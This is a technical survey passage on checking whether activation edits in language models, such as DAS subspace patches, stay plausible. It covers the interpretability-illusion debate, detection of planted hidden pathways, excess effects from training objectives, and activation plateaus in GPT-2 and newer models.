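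Researchers can also vary the context, and they should compare the edited activations with natural activations of the intended class in the same contexts. Otherwise, they might blame the edit for a change that the context causes anyway, as it does here when $c$ is very high. Rare contexts are easy to miss. If one context in a thousand has $c$ in the troublesome range, a test on 100 random contexts has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Grant and colleagues accept that nobody can test every context, and they recommend reporting any departure outside the null-space and testing whether the edit's effect depends on context.

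*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies why merged models fail, follows both recommendations. In one check, a patch changed the model's distribution over the first output token by a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of only 0.003, compared with 0.236 for the main effect under study. The paper still reports how far the patch moved the activations, because unchanged behaviour can't rule out dormant changes.

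### An algorithm for classifying departures

Grant and colleagues offer an algorithm for cases where a departure counts as harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers' computation. The algorithm requires natural activations from the intended class, a wider set of natural activations for evaluation, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are nearest to the edited activation.
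2. Run PCA on these neighbours and choose how many directions to keep.
3. Compute the local PCA residual from the previous section, but keep it as a vector $v$ instead of taking its length.
4. Add $v$ to every activation $x$ in the evaluation set and measure $\Delta(x) = \|\psi(x + v) - \psi(x)\|$.
5. Classify the departure as harmless if the largest $\Delta(x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and as harmful otherwise.

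In the circuit, with both class-A activations as neighbours and one PCA direction, the residual is $(0, 0, 0, -0.5)$ for case 1 and $(0, 0, 0, 0.5)$ for case 2. If we add each residual to all four natural activations, the largest change in $s$ is 0.5 for case 1 and 0.25 for case 2. A tolerance between these values separates the edit that uses the hidden unit from the one that doesn't. With a tolerance below 0.25, both edits count as harmful, and with one of 0.5 or more, both count as harmless. The algorithm gives no rule for choosing the tolerance.

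The result also depends on how the researcher defines $\psi$. Suppose $\psi$ is the circuit's answer instead of its score. The case-1 residual changes none of the four answers. It switches unit 3 on only when added to class-A activations, which already get the answer A. The case-2 residual changes the answer for class B, case 2, from B to A. So the algorithm would classify the edit that uses the hidden unit as harmless and the other edit as harmful.

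The algorithm also misses some harmful edits because it examines only the residual, the part of an edit that the local PCA directions don't cover. The mean of class A has a residual of zero, so the algorithm treats it as harmless at any tolerance, although the circuit assigns it to class B. Using more PCA directions shrinks the residual and makes this error more likely. Adding activations to the evaluation set can only increase the largest change, so a tolerance that works for 30 activations may be too strict for 3,000. Grant and colleagues warn that the algorithm is approximate and especially unreliable for dormant changes, since the evaluation set may not include the contexts in which they have an effect.

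*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score another model's responses), uses fixed thresholds to make the distinction. It flags a patched component whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. A flagged component counts as pernicious if patching it changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and as harmless otherwise.

Neither threshold works well as a general rule. In high dimensions, natural activations already lie far beyond a distance of 2, as the earlier Gaussian example showed. Researchers want a patch to have a large effect on the output, so a threshold on that effect would reject successful patches and accept those that do nothing. Grant and colleagues' algorithm avoids the second problem because it measures the effect of the residual alone, not of the whole edit.

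### Looking for units that should be silent

Grant and colleagues suggest checking which ReLU units an edit switches on. A researcher would record which units are active on natural inputs of the intended class, then look for others that become active in the edited run. A unit that is inactive in 1,000 natural runs could still be active in up to about 0.3% of natural runs, with 95% confidence, and a large layer may have many such units. The researcher therefore needs to compare the number of newly active units in the edited run with the number in held-out natural runs. A newly active unit doesn't necessarily contribute to the edit's effect, so the next step is to switch it off and see whether the effect remains.

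In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a version of this check on models in which they had planted hidden pathways. They used four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and two tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing between "he" and "she". Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest input it received on any of the test prompts, so it stayed inactive unless an edit pushed its input above that threshold. To test whether a successful edit depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back.

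Their own test clamps each unit in the later MLP layers (the parts of a language model that process each position separately) to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, clamping would hold unit 3 at zero. This would remove the effect in case 1 and leave case 2 unchanged.

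The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the probability that the method ranks a random success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a random genuine success. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover the averages for each model and task.

| Method | Pathway drives single units outside their natural range | Every unit stays within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance or local PCA residual | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
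| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Many of the distance scores are below chance, which means that edits working through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the answer, while genuine successes often needed larger ones. The result may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, but it does show that a small distance does not guarantee an ordinary mechanism.

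The high clamping scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the planted units were new ones whose natural range is exactly zero, so clamping them is almost the same operation as the one that defined the correct label. Liu and Chen treat the first column as a sanity check and the second as the informative test.

Another of Grant and colleagues' examples shows why the second column is harder. Suppose that a decision depends on the sign of

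$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural inputs, so they cancel. The base activation $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $y = 1$ and the source $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the source produces $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, which also gives $y = -1$. The edit has reversed the decision through two numbers that normally have no net effect, yet each number in the edited activation has a value that occurs naturally. Only the combination is new. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, but Liu and Chen built a less delicate version by spreading a pathway over 128 existing neurons and keeping each one within its natural range.

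To detect unusual combinations, Liu and Chen projected each later layer's activity onto the directions in which its nearest natural neighbours vary, then clamped it. This raised the score for verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.63 to 0.85, but the score for pronouns in the same model was still only 0.48. Both versions of the test cover only MLP units at the final token position, so they can't detect a pathway through attention or at another position. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which makes the measured loss unreliable.

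Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the same models without planted pathways. For any model and task, clamping the later units reduced the effect of at most 0.8% of successful whole-state, mean-difference and DAS edits by more than the size of a typical natural preference. The exceptions to this pattern came from a version of DAS that could not use the site's main direction of variation or the direction DAS had originally found. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this version's 154 successful edits on verb agreement depended on activity outside the natural range. Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because, without a planted pathway, they had no correct label to check against.

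The low rate for ordinary edits is reassuring only about pathways that show up in single units. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of the successes that relied on such pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations of individually normal values.

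## Checking that a learned subspace does what the model does

Liu and Chen planted the pathways that their tests had to find, but patching along a learned direction can open a similar pathway in an ordinary model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in GPT-2 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. The patch makes the model behave as if a feature had changed, although the patched component doesn't ordinarily carry that feature to the output.

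### A direction made from two unrelated parts

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and suppose that the output is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights $w$. Copying along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to movement along $d$, and the second measures how far apart the two runs are along $d$. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated components. Let $u$ be a direction in which the runs differ but which has no effect on the output, and let $v$ be a perpendicular direction that affects the output but in which the runs don't differ. Makelov and colleagues call $u$ causally disconnected and $v$ dormant. Copying along either one leaves the output unchanged. Copying along $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ changes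 the output by $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot v)(u \cdot \Delta)$, because the difference along $u$ moves the activation along $v$. This equal mixture has the largest effect of any mixture of the two.

Their example is a network that turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes the output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, four runs give these results:

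| Patch | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third number only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the right output without changing $h_3$, the only number through which the input affects the output in a natural run. It uses the difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, to raise $h_2$, which is zero on every natural input. Patching $h_3$ alone also produces an unnatural activation, since $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal in natural runs. This does not undermine claims about the output, because only $h_1$ has the wrong value.

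### The same pattern in GPT-2

The first experiment used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

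Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's 3,072 hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Each patch copies the value along one direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and is meant to make the model choose the wrong name. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data. The table gives the average share of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. A flip is a run in which the wrong name becomes the model's top prediction.

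| What the patch copies | MLP: preference removed | MLP: flips | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part of it that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, copying only the component along the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, although copying the whole activation slightly strengthened it. The next weight matrix maps the activation's 3,072 numbers to 768, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions. Removing the discarded part of the learned direction cut the effect to 13.5%, even though this part can't affect the output on its own. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mixture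 that the theory predicts.

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so the test counted only what three of the name-finding heads read. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. Makelov and colleagues conclude that it represents name order faithfully. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream because everything earlier layers pass on at a position goes through it.

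They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the preference even more than the direction from the real MLP did. So an MLP doesn't need to have learned anything about name order to contain such a direction. It only has to lie between components that communicate the feature, as long as it receives some trace of the feature and can write in the direction that later components read. They therefore expect similar directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

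In the second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues patched GPT2-XL, a larger model, to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along learned directions in the MLP layers often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

This bears on ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a simple update to one MLP's output weights. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's update with an edit to the activations along one direction. They scored each edit by

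$$\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o') - p_{\text{clean}}(o')}{1 - p_{\text{clean}}(o')}$$

where $o'$ is the new answer and a score of 1 means that the model gives it with certainty. Without the ignored part of the direction, every score was below 0.001. Successfully editing a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored it.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these effects are common but reject the word "illusion". They first object to the test that removes the ignored part. In the three-number network, they apply it to $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful. The part of this direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect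 remains, and the test would classify the faithful direction as an illusion.

This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. A patch along a direction requires a vector of length one, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. Rescaling it removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse. The vector becomes $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and the formula for $e(d)$ gives a change of 4 and an output of 5. But the rescaled test is no use in this network, because there is only one output and the part of any direction that affects it is a multiple of $(0, 2, 1)$, so the illusory direction passes too.

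The test can distinguish directions in a real MLP, where the next weights read 768 dimensions. Let $r$ be the part of $d$ that they read, and suppose that the two runs differ exactly along $d$, so that $\Delta = s\,d$ for some number $s$. The rescaled patch then has the effect

$$\frac{(w \cdot r)(r \cdot \Delta)}{\|r\|^2} = s\,(w \cdot r) = s\,(w \cdot d)$$

which is the effect of the original patch. To first order, a direction that matches the change between the runs always passes. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is therefore evidence that the learned MLP direction got most of its difference from one part and its effect from another.

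Wu and colleagues also point out, independently of the counterexample, that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation of a variable can have a large ignored part. In the three-number network, copying along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the natural activation $(5, 0, 5)$, although the output ignores its first number. They also say that interchange interventions stay within the region that natural activations occupy. Whole-state patching does, but two of the patches in the first table leave that region.

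Their other main objection is that the MLP patch changed the prediction in only 4.2% of runs. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and their own work on Alpaca found an IIA of around 85%, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that a single component rarely flips an answer by itself. Four heads write the name-order signal and three are its main readers, so removing nearly half of the preference through one MLP is a large effect. That seems right, but it makes the MLP direction an example of a misleading partial effect rather than of a patch that fully controls the answer.

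Makelov and colleagues also anticipated two deeper objections in the original paper. The first is that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. If we rotate the axes of the three-number network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes the direction that carries the input, and the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They accept this for the toy network but argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix MLP activations with those of other components, which seem to do different jobs. The second objection is that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry name order and cancel each other. They consider exact cancellation unlikely, especially since it would have to occur in every MLP layer where such a direction exists, and the result with random weights supports this view.

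Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It kept the term "illusion" and added that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. This partly addresses the reply's objection that the examples result from how the directions were trained. But overfitting to particular names can't be the whole explanation, since the patch also worked on new names.

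Some of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-documented case as evidence of latent causal structure, and a patch can reveal what a network is able to do. But the −8% from copying the layer-8 MLP's whole activation is strong evidence against the claim that this MLP passes the order of the names to later heads in ordinary runs. It doesn't rule out subspaces whose effects cancel, because copying the whole activation measures only their net effect.

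### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful, yet it removed 140.7% of the model's preference, while copying the whole residual stream removed 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as a reference to ask whether such an excess comes from the network or from how the direction was learned.

The formula for $e(d)$ also describes a nonlinear network approximately, with $w$ now the gradient of the output halfway between the base and source activations. The earlier rule that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole then reads

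$$\sum_j e(d_j) = w \cdot \Delta$$

where the directions $d_j$ span the space and $w \cdot \Delta$ is the first-order effect of copying the whole state.

In the example, the runs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does copying along the first axis. Copying has the largest effect along $d = (0.924, 0.383)$, the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, where it changes the output by 1.207. Copying along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207, so the two changes sum to 1.

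The best direction doesn't isolate the variable any better than the first axis does. Copying along it moves the activation by $(0.854, 0.354)$, which changes the second number even though that number is the same in both runs. If we change the gradient to $(0, 1)$, the first number becomes disconnected and the second dormant. Copying the whole state then has no effect, but copying along the diagonal changes the output by 0.5. This illusion is the extreme case of a more general problem, in which copying along a direction changes the output more than copying the whole state does.

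How large the excess can get depends on the angle $\theta$ between the gradient and the change:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 45° this gives 1.207. In the toy network that chooses between "is" and "are", the gradient $(1, 2)$ and the change $(7, -1)$ are about 72° apart, so copying along one direction can have up to 2.08 times the effect of copying the whole state. Copying the whole state raised $z$ by 5, so no single direction could raise it by more than about 10.4.

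For a set of input pairs, the average effect of a direction $d$ is $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top)$. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is the largest average effect any direction can have, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the average effect of the whole state. The angle formula still applies if all pairs have the same gradient direction.

The training objective determines which of the available effects DAS finds. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding a larger effect. Cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, is nearly effect-seeking because it reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer with certainty, which the model rarely does even on the source input. A target-aimed objective, such as squared error from a chosen effect, penalises overshooting. Methods that use only the activations and their labels,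 such as a difference of means, don't take the size of the effect into account.

### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks from six published sources. The tasks included grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and the name task above. They first patched the readout, the activation at the last position after the last layer. Everything that affects the answer passes through the readout, so copying all of it has exactly the total effect $T$ of replacing the input.

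For each model and task, they trained a single direction with each of four objectives, starting from the same three random points. The objectives were cross-entropy, squared error from each pair's total effect, the average effect itself, and the loss from CDAS, a DAS variant that compares the patched output distribution with the source run's. They excluded combinations of model and task with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168.

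With cross-entropy, the direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of them. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. With squared error, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%, and with the CDAS loss the median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that changing only the objective removes most of the excess. At the readout, their medians suggest that squared error removes about 95% or more, since even the model with the smallest median excess had one of 0.64 times $T$ under cross-entropy. (This compares separate medians, so the share in any particular case could be quite different.)

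On tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the angle formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. The formula's predictions from the training pairs were typically within 2.1% to 5.6% of the largest effect that a direct search found. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, whose limit on final scores makes the first-order approximation less accurate.

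In nearly all the cases where cross-entropy could have exceeded $T$ but didn't, the base answer was "ever". The models gave this word a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering the base answer's score reduces the cross-entropy loss in proportion to that answer's probability, so lowering it further would have reduced the loss very little. This supports the claim that the objective matters, because the excess shrank where increasing it would barely have reduced the loss.

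The whole state could also look weak because a second feature pulled the output the other way. In the agreement tasks of CausalGym, a benchmark for comparing these methods, the two sentences in each pair differ in their nouns as well as in grammatical number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, the median effect was 1.20 to 2.14 times $T$, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 before. The excess also persisted on new sentence templates for the name task.

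### Inside the network

At earlier layers, copying the whole activation at one position doesn't usually have the full effect $T$, so a subspace's effect has to be compared with $G$, the measured effect of patching the whole state at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared subspace and whole-state patches at 18,221 sites in six models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Each site was one region of the sentence at one layer, and they patched the activation at the region's last token. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 sites (90%).

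Patching the whole state might have a weak effect because the state works only together with another part of the sentence. They therefore defined a stronger reference, $G^*$, as either the effect of patching the site alone or the effect the site adds when patched together with one other region of the same layer, whichever was larger on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded $G^*$ at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small (median $0.04T$), but one in ten was above $0.43T$.

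Much of the excess depends on attention. A patch can change how strongly a later head attends to the edited position as well as the information the head reads there. Let $a$ be the gradient of the head's attention score for that position. To first order, copying the whole state changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while the best single direction changes it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a \cdot \Delta + \|a\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

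Suppose the head gives the position 1% of its attention, $a \cdot \Delta = 0$, and $\|a\|\,\|\Delta\| = 12$. Copying the whole state leaves the attention at 1%. Copying along the best direction raises the score by 6, which raises the attention to about 80%.

To measure this effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. Fixing the weights removed 58% of the total excess over $G$, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, copying the whole layer 10 activation at the verb of a movie review moved the answer by $0.09T$, while patching the DAS direction moved it by $0.86T$. With attention fixed, the DAS effect fell to $0.09T$.

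Replacing cross-entropy with squared error doesn't solve the problem here if the target is still $T$. The median effect was $0.09T$ above $G$, compared with $0.11T$ for cross-entropy, because the target was the full effect even at sites that normally produce only part of it. When the target was $G$, the learned effect was close to $G$ across the sites. This confirms that the objective controls the size of the effect, but it isn't independent evidence that the direction is right, because a researcher has to measure $G$ before training with it as the target.

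The excess can occur without training. Outside the name task, the difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. This agrees with the geometry of the two-number example and shows that the network already allows the excess that DAS finds.

### A benchmark that rewards the excess

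CausalGym ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output. In its published results for 29 tasks, the median score of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of the tasks. With this corrected, differences of means and simple classifiers scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than every other method.

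When the experiments were rebuilt in six models, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching because it had larger effects at the same places, not because it found better places to patch. The evidence comes from the region where DAS did best in each layer. In those regions, DAS's excess over $G^*$ was 1.02 to 1.08 times the whole gap between the DAS and whole-state scores. CausalGym also measures selectivity, which is how much a method's score falls when the labels are arbitrary. By that measure, DAS was typically no better than whole-state patching except in the two smallest of nine models.

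In 317 of the cases at the readout where DAS exceeded $T$, DAS and whole-state patching both changed every answer correctly, so IIA didn't show the difference between them.

In a well-known result, Tigges and colleagues reported that a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b achieved 109.8% of the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the true score may not be above 100%.

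### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect $e$ alongside whole-state patching:

1. Measure $G^*$ at the same site, with a confidence interval. At the readout it equals $T$.
2. Report $e/G^*$. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If $e$ is clearly positive but $G^*$ is not, don't treat $e$ as evidence that the network uses the site.

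At each step, the researcher should also fix the attention weights to see how much of the effect depends on them. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. These are some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of $T$. The first four rows are for a review containing "sweet" and "cherished", and the last is for a different sentence.

| Site | Learned effect $e$ | $G^*$ | $e/G^*$ | Share of $e$ removed by fixing attention |
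|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 12% |

Fixing attention can't identify every excess effect. When the patch is at the readout, no attention remains between it and the answer, so the share attributed to attention is zero even though the learned effect is three times the reference.

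The reference also has weaknesses. $G^*$ includes at most one other region, so it misses effects that need three regions together. Whole-state patching can overshoot when it covers only some positions. In Pythia-410m, patching the two sentiment words together had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input. A $G^*$ near zero also can't rule out subspaces whose effects cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. That justifies the claim that the site as a whole passes on little, but a researcher studying the site's parts may care about the effects that cancel.

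The theory behind the check is less reliable inside the network than at the readout. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. Both $e$ and $G^*$ are measured directly, so comparing them doesn't depend on the theory. The work is a recent preprint and covers only models without instruction tuning. Its experiments involved copying between runs, so the numbers don't carry over to steering, including the steering in Anthropic's audits.

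A ratio above one doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. In the name task, the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole state, but the heads that use the signal do read that direction. An edit can also be implausible when its ratio is exactly one. In the two-number example, copying along the gradient, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by exactly 1, just as copying the whole state does. But it moves the activation by $(0.5, 0.5)$, which changes the second number more than the direction with the inflated effect does. The illusory direction in the three-number network also has exactly the effect of the whole state. Both edits would pass a check on effect size, and a researcher would detect them only by noticing that the second number had changed when it is the same in both natural runs.

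## Testing how later layers respond to an edited activation

Perturbing an edited activation and measuring how the output changes gives evidence that distance and effect size can't. In several language models, it takes a lot of noise to change the output when the activation is natural, but less when it is a random vector with the same mean and covariance. If the output is much more sensitive to noise in an edited activation than in natural ones, the later layers probably don't process the edited activation as they would a natural one.

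### The flat stretch around a natural activation

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token passages of web text and changed the activation at the last position, just before the second layer. In one version they kept the activation's length fixed and rotated it:

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\; \|x\|\, u$$

Here $x$ is the original activation and $u$ is a perpendicular vector of length one that sets the direction of the change. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token distribution is unchanged and grows as it departs from the original.

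When the researchers rotated natural activations in random directions, the output barely changed until about 40°. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started instead from a random vector, drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural activations, the output began to change immediately. Fréchet distance cannot distinguish these two kinds of starting point because their means and covariances match.

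A 40° rotation moves an activation by $2\sin 20^\circ \approx 0.68$ times its length. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, give a typical length of about 56 at this layer, so the rotation moves the activation about 38 units. That is large compared with the 40 to 50 units that typically separate two natural activations.

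Heimersheim and Mendel explain the plateau as noise suppression. On their account, the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature causes small false readings of others, and the network must filter them out. Heimersheim and Mendel suppose that an activation has roughly 100 active features out of 20,000. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random step of length 20 would change the reading of a typical feature by only $20/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.7$, and the largest of 20,000 such changes would be about 3. A threshold of 5 would block all of these changes, but a step of just over 5 along a single feature's direction would cross it.

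One reader of the post objected that the results don't require superposition, because a model that performs well has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the few directions that later layers read. Heimersheim replied that this explains why we should expect plateaus but not how the network produces them. The plateaus are useful for testing edits whichever explanation is right.

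Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, later moved activations in GPT-2 Large gradually from one prompt's value to another's and recorded the effect at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter with each layer. Fixing the MLP outputs at their average over the path removed the plateaus, but fixing the attention outputs made little difference. An edit near the end of a model therefore leaves few layers to flatten the response, so a fair comparison needs natural activations from the same layer rather than the 40° figure from GPT-2 Small.

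### Stable regions

A plateau can extend a long way towards the next natural activation. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took activations $A$ and $B$ from two prompts, after the first layer, and measured

$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

at 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $F$ is the rest of the network up to its last layer, running on the first prompt. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the curve was flat near both ends with a sharp jump between them. For two sentences that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a crossing between two stable regions and the second as movement within one.

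They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, a 2026 study described below found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

An activation a quarter of the way from $A$ to $B$ may resemble no natural activation and still give almost the same output as $A$. The departure could be harmless for claims about the output, even though a distance measure would count against it. An edit that stops where the output changes steeply is more worrying, because a slightly weaker or stronger version could give a different answer. But stability doesn't prove that an edit is plausible. If an edit pushes a hidden unit far past its threshold, a little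 noise won't switch the unit off, and the output may be as stable as the output from a natural activation.

### Do some directions take effect sooner?

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving a natural activation towards another natural one changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector with matching mean and covariance. Giglemiani and colleagues measured this on 1,000 prompts by finding the point where the final layer's activation changed fastest. They also tried synthetic targets built from SAE features.

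| Target of the move | Average length of the move at the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 20.6 |
| Random vector, matched mean and covariance | 26.2 |
| SAE features matched for how often they are active | 24.8 |
| SAE features also matched for similarity to one another | 21.7 |

However, the comparison has a complication, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. A move from $x$ towards $x'$ gives

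$$x + t(x' - x) = (1 - t)x + t x'$$

so it removes part of the original activation as well as adding part of another. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved along $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two activations unrelated to $x$. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, over about 2 million tokens, differences between natural activations then had nearly the same effect as differences between random vectors with the natural covariance. Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result about directions.

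The subtraction can't be the whole explanation, since both of the original directions were also computed by subtracting the base activation. The two experiments may also measure different things. A move towards $x'$ ends at a natural activation, which has its own plateau, while adding $x_1 - x_2$ doesn't move towards any particular activation. If so, the original result is about an edit's endpoint, which is what someone judging the edit needs to know about, and the correction is about its direction.

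Tests on newer models use directions with a known meaning. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports that differences of means for concepts such as gender or programming language had much stronger effects than SAE features or random directions in three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, then asked whether one such direction has more effect than a mixture of two. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the sizes of change at which each direction alone brings the output to a set threshold, and let $r$ be the size that a mixture at angle $\varphi$ needs. They fitted

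$$\left(\frac{r\cos\varphi}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{r\sin\varphi}{r_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, mixtures work as well as the pure directions once we allow for each direction's sensitivity. If $p$ is larger, mixtures need a bigger change. In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for differences of means and 2.02 for differences between randomly paired activations. The pattern held in five other models.

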